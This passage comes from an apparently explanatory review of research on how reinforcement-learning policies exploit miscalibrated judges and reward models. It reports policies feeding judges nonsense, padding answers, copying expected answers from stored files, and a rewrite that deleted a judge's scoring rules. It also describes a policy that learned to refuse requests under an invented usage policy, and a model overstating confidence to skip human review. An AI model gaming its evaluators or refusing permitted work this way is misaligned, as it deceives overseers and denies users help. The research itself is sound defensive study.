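| Exact (average of two runs) | equals true value | 0.871 |
| Checks that the cited features suffice to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Checks that the relevant features are among those cited | 0.974 | 0.692 |
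| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third evaluators do not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite more of them. One explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The third evaluator's score had differed from the true value by 0.09 on average on test explanations that the researchers had written to cover a wide range of quality, so its calibration error on those explanations was at most 0.09. After training, its calibration error was at least 0.28.

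The last evaluator looked the worst before training. It was no better than chance at telling which of two explanations was more faithful, while the second evaluator was right about 79% of the time. But the last evaluator did less harm, because almost every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, which left no score differences for training to act on in 137 of the 150 steps. Replications on other models and hardware confirmed that the second evaluator lowers true value compared with exact rewards, but the size of the loss varied.

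Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a judge's errors directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer, and the judge marked which ones the model's answer met. A panel of three stronger models checked the judge's decisions every 25 training steps. When the judge marked a criterion as met, the researchers counted that as an error only if all three panel models disagreed.

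| Judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that were wrong, during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39% rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last two columns are not directly comparable, because a new credit is one that the previous version of the policy did not get. Some of the rise might also be an artefact, because a policy that has stopped improving earns few legitimate new credits, so the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of them. But other evidence also points to exploitation. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and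 had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The weak judge typically gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the specific claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

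The strong judge applied the rubrics fairly accurately, but the rubrics did not fully capture the quality the researchers cared about. After a model was trained with this judge on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, and under 9% was for errors or other faults to avoid.

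### When the reference judge is wrong too

A panel of strong models can share the weaknesses of the judge it checks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained policies against the small judges. Some of the small judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately.

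When the policy was trained against a judge that did not reason, that judge's score for it rose towards the maximum of 9, while the large judge's score for it eventually fell. Using a larger non-reasoning judge for training only delayed the fall. With the main reasoning judges, the large judge's score rose too, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps, so the training would look successful from the scores alone.

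The researchers then read about 100 outputs from one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B. It had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that prohibited the request, and add a note praising the refusal. The large judge gave these outputs high scores, even after the researchers revised its instructions to warn against the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

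Agreement with the large judge on a fixed test set did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge that did not reason scored 87.8 and a smaller reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet only the policies trained with the reasoning judge did well under the large judge. A rising score from an independent model is therefore weak evidence of quality unless someone also reads the outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues partly address this by showing that their panel agrees with human experts about as often as the experts agree with each other. But that comparison also uses a fixed set of answers, not answers shaped by training.

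### Which errors training finds

An evaluator's error does no harm if the policy never produces outputs that trigger it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether this explains which errors a policy learns to exploit. Their judges checked answers to mathematics problems against a reference solution. The six judges they measured were 93% to 99% accurate on the policy's own answers, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. But most of the judges sometimes accepted nonsense, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:".

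For each type of nonsense, the researchers calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded examples expected per training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this type × share of these that the judge accepts.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model wrote such nonsense unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three runs without any intervention showed no exploitation in 300 steps. So before most runs, they added 14 types of nonsense to the model's fine-tuning data at different rates.

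Policies then exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In all 12, the policy first exploited the type of nonsense with the highest exposure. That was also the type the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12. Policies did not learn to exploit any type with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. Of two related judges, policies exploited the more accurate one (98% against 93%) in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted the common types of nonsense more often.

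None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. In a group of eight, an answer gets a boost of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, the only accepted answer may be nonsense, which then gets the larger boost.

This helps explain why actual training may fall short of the ideal policy in the amplification example. With 256 responses per step, as in these experiments, a 0.1% slice that always gets full marks has an exposure of about 0.26. In the 12 runs, exploitation began only after a few hundred rewarded examples, which would take perhaps a thousand steps or more to accumulate at the slice's initial rate. A short run might never exploit the slice, but a longer run or a larger batch could.

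A policy seems to find an evaluator's errors most easily when they accompany good work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as self-praise or a particular word. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the three earliest cases, the feature had been about equally common in good and bad answers, or slightly more common in good ones, while in the two latest it had been much more common in bad ones. Six cases are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern fits the research-report example, where training at first reinforces the description because it accompanies the check. Exploiting the bias could also make the model much worse. Training on medical questions raised its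 HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

An evaluator with a lower initial error rate can still produce a worse policy. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a verifier that accepted wrong numerical answers if they were close enough to the right one. During training, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100%. Accepting near misses on only one side, either too high or too low, lowered the initial error rate but led to worse policies, probably because the model then had a consistent direction in which to err.

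A less accurate judge can also produce a better policy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but produced better policies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that giving judges a finer rating scale often improved training without consistently making their judgments more accurate. A finer scale creates fewer ties, so there are more score differences to train on.

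### Judges that held up

Several judges in these experiments did no measurable harm. In the study by Arunkumar and colleagues, a language-model judge did about as well as the exact evaluator, but it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program did the rest. An evaluator that could not tell some related features apart also did little harm; true value ended at 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs. Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation of xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, which accepted each type of nonsense on at most 0.4% of problems.

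Successes on open-ended questions are more qualified. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on medical questions with five judges, all using the same rubrics. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five judges, also graded the benchmark, so the test was not fully independent.

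Some of the trained models also became very wordy. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, 97% of answers hit a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 4% before training. Under that limit, the trained model scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. The same judge held up best for Mahmoud and colleagues, so a good result with one training set-up may not carry over to another. For the model trained with GPT-4o-mini, adding a length penalty cut the share of overlong answers from 43% to 0.2% and slightly raised its score.

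*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller test with an independent judge. A model's average score on 81 instruction-following prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 when scored by the judge used in training, and from 0.772 to 0.795 when scored by a different model. The gain under the second judge was therefore about 60% as large. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 under the first judge but only from 25 to 26 under the second.

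### The trained model's own confidence

Other experiments measure the policy's calibration rather than the evaluator's, testing whether training makes a model overconfident in its own answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with rewards based on checking its final answers. Training made the model's answers more accurate, but it also raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its calibration error on competition problems from 0.312 to 0.362.

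An April 2026 study, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, found no significant change in calibration when researchers rewarded a similar model for agreeing with wrong answers they had planted, with an extra reward for sounding certain. Calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103 (p = 0.38). The training may have been too weak to have much effect, since the model tended to correct the planted answers in tests before training.

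The two kinds of calibration overlap when a model's stated confidence determines whether a person reviews its work, because the model is then, in effect, scoring its own outputs. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse a model that is rewarded for accurate confidence and also for work it may do without review. Suppose it can skip review by stating at least 90% confidence, but its true chance of success is 70%. With a squared penalty for inaccurate confidence, overstating it by 0.2 lowers the model's expected reward for accuracy by 0.2² = 0.04 points. If the expected reward for skipping review exceeds this, the model maximizes its total expected reward by claiming 90%.

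## New policies and adversarial outputs

An evaluator calibrated on one policy's outputs often has to score outputs from other sources. A company might switch its chatbot to a new model developed without the evaluator. An optimizer might repeatedly revise the chatbot using the evaluator's scores as feedback. Or someone might write answers specifically to fool the evaluator. Calibration can fail in each case, and passing a test for one is weak evidence that it will hold in the others.

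### Moving a calibration to a new policy

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan generated answers to 4,961 prompts with five policies. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap judge, scored every answer, and GPT-5's scores, from 0 to 1, stood in for true value. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a calibration curve f on a sample of one policy's answers to convert the judge's score into an expected true value, then applied the curve to the other four policies.

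An answer's residual is V − f(S), its true value minus its calibrated score. Averaged over a new policy π,

E_π[V − f(S)] = E_π[V] − E_π[f(S)],

so the mean residual is exactly the error in the policy's average calibrated score. The test labels a sample of the new policy's answers and checks whether their mean residual differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy.

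| Policy | Difference from the calibration policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | New random seed only | No significant error |
| Premium | Larger model | No significant error |
| Changed prompt | Different instructions | No significant error |
| Unhelpful | Deliberately poor, confusing answers | Overestimated by 0.31 |

The failure is due to distribution shift, a change in the source of the outputs. There was no optimization pressure, because nobody had trained any of these policies on the judge's scores or used the scores to choose between answers. For the same reason, the three passes don't show that the judge would stay calibrated under optimization. A model trained against this judge could fail the test even if it started from the clone.

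A calibration can fail to transfer even if the judge is equally accurate on both policies. As with Smith and Winkler's shrinkage, a calibrated score mixes the judge's estimate with the average quality of the calibration source. Suppose the old chatbot's answers average 60 points and the shrinkage factor is 0.5. A new chatbot averages 40 points, and the judge's raw scores for it also average 40. The calibrated scores will average 60 + 0.5 × (40 − 60) = 50, which is 10 points too high. In general, for a shrinkage factor k and average qualities m (old) and m′ (new),

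overestimate = (1 − k) × (m − m′).

This effect overrates worse policies and underrates better ones, but it keeps them in the right order. It may explain part of the 0.31. Another possible cause is that the fitted curve is flat beyond the range of scores it was fitted on, so it cannot lower the scores of very bad answers any further.

Landesberg and Narayan saw the same effect in a separate experiment, where the judge predicted which of two answers people preferred. The first answer won in about 51% of the test pairs. When they calibrated on data where it won 30% of the time, their estimates were 0.14 too low, and when it won 70% of the time, they were 0.14 too high. About 70% of the difference in win rates between the calibration and test data therefore carried over into the estimates.

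An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, avoids this problem by using the judge's error rates:

share correct = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate).

These two rates describe the judge's behaviour on wrong and right answers separately, so they need not change when the proportion of right answers does. Under the same shifts, the correction's average error stayed below 0.007. However, its confidence intervals were about nine times wider in a comparison without a shift, and it corrects a policy's average score but not the scores of individual answers.

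The error rates can also change with the policy. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably harder to spot. This effect makes better policies look too good, the opposite of the shrinkage effect, so a developer can't assume the direction of the error.

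When an evaluator scores unfinished work, a new policy can change the true value of that work. Process reward models estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, which depends on who finishes it. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the total error into the evaluator's error for the original policy and the difference between the two policies' success rates. If the original model would complete a partial solution correctly 70% of the time and the new one 40%, a score of 0.7 is exact for the original model but 0.3 too high for the new one. In the same paper, errors were much larger on an unfamiliar set of geometry problems than on familiar problems, even with the same policy. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that process reward models consistently overestimated success, especially for weaker models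 and harder problems. Several standard recalibration methods worked poorly on competition problems unlike those used to fit them.

Sometimes the judge can't see the evidence it needs to assess the new outputs. *OSReward* (2026) tested eight judges of AI agents that operate computers, showing them the last five screenshots of each run. On runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37%. Recalibration could lower the scores of long runs, but it couldn't recover the missing evidence.

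A model may also be a poor judge of its own work. Landesberg and Narayan found that when GPT-4o-mini scored its own programs, the calibrated scores were 0.065 too high on average.

Errors may remain even when a policy passes the residual test, because overestimates on some answers can cancel underestimates on others. The judge that preferred the worse answers about both installation and billing would have a mean residual of zero on its calibration data. Errors on one answer in a thousand would move the mean by only 0.001. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also testing the residuals in each tenth of the score range, which would catch some of these errors.

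### Learning from the judge's verdicts

An optimizer that receives repeated feedback can find a judge's weaknesses without any change to the underlying model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that improved AI agents by rewriting their instructions. One language model diagnosed the agent's failures, another drafted new instructions, and the system kept changes that did not lower the agent's pass rate. A typical run had only about five rounds.

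The agent that adopted the judge's preferred phrasing explained problems in contracts, and the judge checked whether its explanations matched a human reviewer's. Nobody told the optimizer which phrasing the judge preferred, but its new instructions raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without really improving the explanations. Each set of contract clauses scored this way had at most 19 cases, so the increase probably reflects only about ten explanations.

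Each new set of instructions depended on the judge's earlier verdicts and changed all the agent's later answers. The best-of-N bound, under which no output becomes more than N times as likely, therefore doesn't apply. The five rounds would have been very weak optimization if each had only drawn another answer from the same policy.

The developers also tried to improve a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. They compared its ratings with reference labels for 54 code repositories and revised its instructions over six rounds.

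| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for one kind of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

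The paper concludes that rewriting the scoring rules stopped helping, while requiring the judge to write an explanation before choosing a score worked. The last change is plausible and easy to make, but the judge matched only three more repositories than it had at the start. The developers ran each version once, with models from a single family.

The labels are another weakness. Senior engineers labelled only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a language model tuned to match those engineers labelled the other 39. This makes it harder to interpret the drop in agreement from 80% on the tuning subset to 51.9% on the full set. The paper gives the subset's size as 15 in one place and 10 in another. If the subset was the 15 human-labelled repositories, and the judge's results on them were the same in both tests, then the judge matched 12 of those 15 labels but only 16 of the other 39. Overfitting could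 explain this gap, but so could differences between the human and model labels.

The system also exploited faults outside the judge. In an early version, one rewrite deleted the code judge's scoring rules, and the judge stopped producing readable scores. The surrounding software replaced each missing score with a 3, which happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's original scores. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the broken judge.

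In another example, agents with access to stored files copied the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without those files. The developers caught the copying because one case had a mistaken reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. They later planted such cases so that a perfect score would reveal cheating.

A second language model that reviewed proposed changes did not reliably prevent failures. Over about 50 rounds, automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of these, including one that cut an agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The paper is a case study of one organization's systems, so it shows that these failures occur in practice but not how common they are.

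### Meaningless and altered outputs

A judge can agree closely with people on ordinary answers and still accept responses that contain no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question from one of five sets of reasoning problems, a reference answer and one of ten meaningless responses. They also measured the judges' agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

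| Judge | Agreement with people | Meaningless responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |

The "worst case" is the combination of response and problem set with the highest acceptance rate. Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted meaningless responses more than four times as often. Claude Sonnet 4 was 95% accurate on a public benchmark for judges, yet accepted the same meaningless response on 57.7% of competition mathematics problems.

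Asking judges to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%. Hiding the question worked better for mathematics, where the judge could still compare the response with the reference answer. It cut the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on broader reasoning questions.

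These judges are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but progress has been uneven. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as referees of a role-playing game. When players worded their requests persuasively, GPT-5 made the wrong ruling 14.3% of the time, the later GPT-5.4 18.2%, and GPT-5.5 7.2%. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was 3.1%, only slightly below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.4%.

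*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared 15 kinds of attack on LLM judges and eight defences, and found that a judge's robustness depended strongly on both its prompt template and its model. A developer who changes either one therefore needs to repeat the robustness tests.

Attackers can also exploit evaluators that aren't language models. *Checking the Checkers* cites an attack on test suites for software repairs. With one attempt per task, the attack found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks, and repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%. A test suite's failure rate on ordinary programs would not show how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts.

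Reward models can also change their preferences in response to alterations that should make no difference. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of alteration to an existing benchmark of better and worse answers. Some changed only wording or formatting, while others added distractions or typing errors. All ten reward models became less accurate, and many alterations pushed accuracy below 50%, the level of random guessing. In one mathematics test, swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

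### What adversarial training changes

The simplest remedy is to train the evaluator to correctly score examples that fooled earlier versions. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 responses without useful content, all labelled as incorrect, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined data accepted the ten test responses 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% in the worst case. Its agreement with people was 0.90.

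Most of that improvement came from ordinary training. The original Qwen2.5 7B model accepted 12.6% of meaningless responses, and a version trained only on the 160,000 ordinary examples accepted 1.1%. The adversarial examples mainly helped with the remaining cases, cutting the worst acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the judge had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. But the test covered only one family of attacks.

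Robustness training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase.

| Task | Ordinary inputs, before → after | Altered inputs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

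The new training also helped with alterations other than paraphrases. However, the researchers measured robustness by how far accuracy fell when they altered the inputs, which can overstate the benefit. On safety questions, the fall shrank from 9.2 points with standard training to 5.8 with the new training, even though the new reward model was less accurate on both original and altered inputs. The best evidence that the new training was useful is that policies optimized against the robust reward model produced the better output in up to 59% of comparisons with policies optimized against the standard one.

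In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to search for a reward model's mistakes. They rewarded a policy for writing responses that that model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. An attack succeeded if the first model scored the policy's response above an ordinary response that human annotators preferred.

| Target reward model | Success of the attacking policy | Success of ordinary overoptimization |
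|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% |

The annotators judged 50 examples for each method. The figures show how often a determined search succeeds, so they don't predict how often normal training would find the same errors. The weaknesses differed between models, and attacks rarely transferred from one to another. Llama 405B, which served as an automatic judge, rated only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B as successful, while people rated 83% as successful. The researchers suggest that the bad responses may have fooled the automatic judge as well.

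They then added about 1,000 of the attacking policy's responses to the reward model's training data, each paired with a better response, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could then train against the reward model for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. In a controlled version of the experiment, peak quality during training improved only slightly, so the main benefit was delaying the decline.

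The whole procedure used about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The attack relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses responses that both wrongly score highly. A failed attack is therefore evidence of robustness to that attack, but other errors are still possible.

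### Does uncertainty rise with error?

As Demski argued in the debate over Goodhart's law, a system can be calibrated without recognizing unfamiliar cases. Real evaluators might still be less certain about them, but Llama 3 70B accepted four out of five meaningless responses when it could have rejected them all. A yes-or-no verdict can hide doubt, though, so some researchers have measured uncertainty directly.

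A score of 0.5 could mean that half of such answers are correct, or that the evaluator has never seen anything similar. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) separates these cases and tests whether a reward model's uncertainty responds to inconsistent human labels and to unfamiliar inputs. Only uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs would indicate that the calibration may not apply.

A common way to estimate it is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes how such methods turn each score into a range:

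score ± β × uncertainty,

where β here controls the width of the range. An optimizer can then aim for the bottom of the range, which penalizes outputs the evaluator is unsure about.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether reward models disagree more on worse responses. They trained two reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true value. On ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and true value was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality. On responses from the attacking policy, the correlation was −0.70, so the responses with the most disagreement tended to be much worse.

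The second result is weaker evidence than it looks that uncertainty rises with error. The researchers trained the attacking policy to find responses that one model scored highly and the other scored poorly. The first model's scores were similar for ordinary and adversarial responses, so strong disagreement mostly meant a low score from the second model. The experiment shows that the second model often gave low scores to flawed responses that the first scored highly. It can't show how often both models would score a flawed response highly, because the training steered the policy away from those cases.

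Shared errors appear to be common among language-model judges. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges carried only about two effective votes. Under the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, n judges whose errors have correlation ρ are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Nine judges would be worth two if the correlation were about 0.44. Adding more judges of the same kind would then help very little, since the formula never rises above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

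Penalizing disagreement between evaluators can remove some errors, but the optimizer can still exploit the errors they share. In this invented example, two evaluators score three answers, and each answer's penalized score is the average of its two scores minus half the gap between them.

| Answer | First score | Second score | Average | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
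| Bad, fools one evaluator | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Bad, fools both | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

If only the first two answers are available, the penalty changes the choice from the bad answer to the good one. Once a search produces the third answer, both rules select it. Bukharin and colleagues similarly summarize earlier experiments as showing that groups of reward models slowed the exploitation of errors but did not prevent it.

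## Stronger forms of calibration

An ordinary calibration curve averages over all outputs that share a score, and optimization can change the mix of outputs at each score. A developer could therefore require the evaluator's scores to match average true value within chosen groups of outputs as well as overall. Adding more groups covers more kinds of optimization but makes the requirement harder to meet.

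### Calibration on many groups at once

An evaluator is multicalibrated over a family of groups if, for every group g in the family,

E[V | S = s, output in g] = s, for every score s.

Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within each group in a chosen family, and the groups can overlap. Researchers in algorithmic fairness introduced it in 2018 so that predictions about people would be right on average for each demographic group as well as for the whole population. For a chatbot, the family might include billing questions, long answers and answers that cite the documentation.

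The judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor trained against shows why pooled calibration may not be enough. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, and froze it. On their full set of mathematics problems, training with the judge worked about as well as training with the answer key (76.8% against 76.9% on a standard test). But on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave an average score of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. Training with the judge on those problems alone still improved the policy, to 74.1%. Training with the answer key on the same problems reached 75.3%, though the difference could be due to chance.

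The judge from earlier gives 0.8 both to answers that cite the documentation and to answers that don't. The two groups are equally common, but 90% of the answers with citations are correct, compared with 70% of those without. To be multicalibrated over the two groups, the judge would have to score answers with citations 0.9 and those without 0.7.

The reweighting result then applies to more optimizers, because the density ratio w can depend on the group as well as the score. If training made uncited answers more common, the average score would now fall along with the share of correct answers.

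### The transfer result

For any new policy π that reweights the starting policy's outputs,

E_π[V] − E_π[S] = E₀[w × (V − S)].

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, used this identity to show when a predictor fitted to one population gives accurate averages in another. They worked with a weaker form of multicalibration, often called multiaccuracy, which requires

|E₀[c × (V − S)]| ≤ α, for every function c in the family.

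Here c gives each output a weight. For a simple group, c is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. If w is in the family, the error in the new policy's average score is at most α. If w is only close to some member c, the difference between them adds to the error. When scores and true values lie between 0 and 1,

error ≤ α + E₀[|w − c|].

The developer needs to know in advance only that the new policy's density ratio w will be in or near the family, not what the policy will be. For best-of-N, w depends on the score, so the family must include functions of the score as well as functions of the output's content.

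Now suppose 2% of the cited answers have an irrelevant citation, and only 41% of these are correct, compared with 91% of those with a relevant citation. Overall, 90% of cited answers are still correct.

| Policy | Relevant citation | Irrelevant citation | No citation | Original score | Two-group score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% |
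| Cites less often | 24.5% | 0.5% | 75% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Always adds a citation | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 66% |

The two-group scores are exact for the second policy because it changes only the balance between the groups. They fail for the third because it also changes the mix inside the cited group, making irrelevant citations 50 times as common. A separate group for irrelevant citations would fix this, but the company would have to think of that group or find it in the data.

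The guarantee also weakens as optimization concentrates on rarer outputs. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, extend the theory and show that if a policy comes to produce outputs from only one group, the bound becomes α divided by that group's original share of outputs. With α = 0.001 and a share of 0.1%, the bound is 1, which is useless. Best-of-N magnifies calibration error in the same way.

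Kim and colleagues tested the idea by predicting 15-year death rates. They fitted a model to one US health survey and applied it to another with a different mix of people, where the true rate was 17.6%. The first survey's average was off by 10.1 percentage points. An ordinary machine-learning model was off by 1.1 points, and multicalibration reduced that error to 0.5 points. For people over 75, however, the error rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points after multicalibration.

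A second test, on voting rates, used much stronger shifts. A version that searched for errors with decision trees handled shifts generated by a decision tree, but left considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic regression. The family of models used to search for errors therefore has to suit the shift. Neither test involved anyone optimizing against the predictions.

Developers can build a multicalibrated evaluator by boosting. An auditing program finds the group or function that best predicts the evaluator's remaining errors, adjusts the scores to remove that pattern, and repeats until the largest violation it finds on labelled data is small. Ye and Li prove that if the auditor can use only a fixed list of groups, more rounds never extend the guarantee beyond combinations of those groups. An auditor that fits decision trees can reach a much larger family. In Ye and Li's simulations,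 using more groups and narrower score bands improved calibration but could slightly raise overall squared error, especially when few examples were left in each combination of group and band.

### Calibration under every reweighting

A developer who can't predict what the optimizer will do might want scores that stay right on average under every possible reweighting. Suppose

E₀[w × (V − S)] = 0

for every set of non-negative weights that average to 1. Pick any single output y that the starting policy can produce, with probability π₀(y). Let w be 1/π₀(y) for that output and zero for all others. These weights average to 1, and the new policy always produces y. The equation becomes

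E[V | y] − S(y) = 0.

The score must therefore equal the expected true value of y, and the same argument works for every other output. If the requirement allows an error of up to ε, each individual score can be wrong by at most ε.

Calibration this strong requires the judge to be accurate on each output separately. If every answer is either correct or incorrect, the judge must never be wrong. A language model that gives every possible next word some probability, however small, could produce any text. The requirement then covers practically anything anyone could write, and no set of labels could confirm that the judge meets it.

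*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves that a multicalibrated predictor has nearly the lowest possible squared error on every new population if the family is rich enough and includes the relevant density ratios. With ten possible scores, the theorem guarantees a squared error within 0.03 of the best possible only if the mean squared calibration error is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. A predictor with a much larger calibration error might still do well, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

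All of these results also assume that the relation between an output and its true value stays fixed, which can fail if the evaluator sees only part of what matters. In the research-report example, training taught a model to describe checks it had not made. If nothing in the text distinguishes a false description from a true one, no group defined by the text can separate them. Wu, Cui and colleagues extend multicalibration to some shifts of this kind by letting groups depend on the true value as well as the input. But some families of groups then become impossible to satisfy. For example, if the group weight is the true value itself, the predictor would have to predict every label exactly, including its random noise.

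### When the evaluator shapes the outputs

In the health surveys, correcting the model did not change who took part. An optimizer is harder to deal with because it responds to the correction.

The original judge in the citation example scored all answers 0.8, so training did not favour citations. The company's corrected judge scores cited answers 0.2 higher than uncited ones. That difference is accurate for the starting policy, but it also rewards a model for adding irrelevant citations, which the original judge did not do.

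In general, the density ratio w depends on the evaluator S. If the company changes S to make it accurate under the current policy, the optimizer produces a different policy, with a different w. The company therefore needs an evaluator that is calibrated on the outputs of the policy trained against that evaluator.

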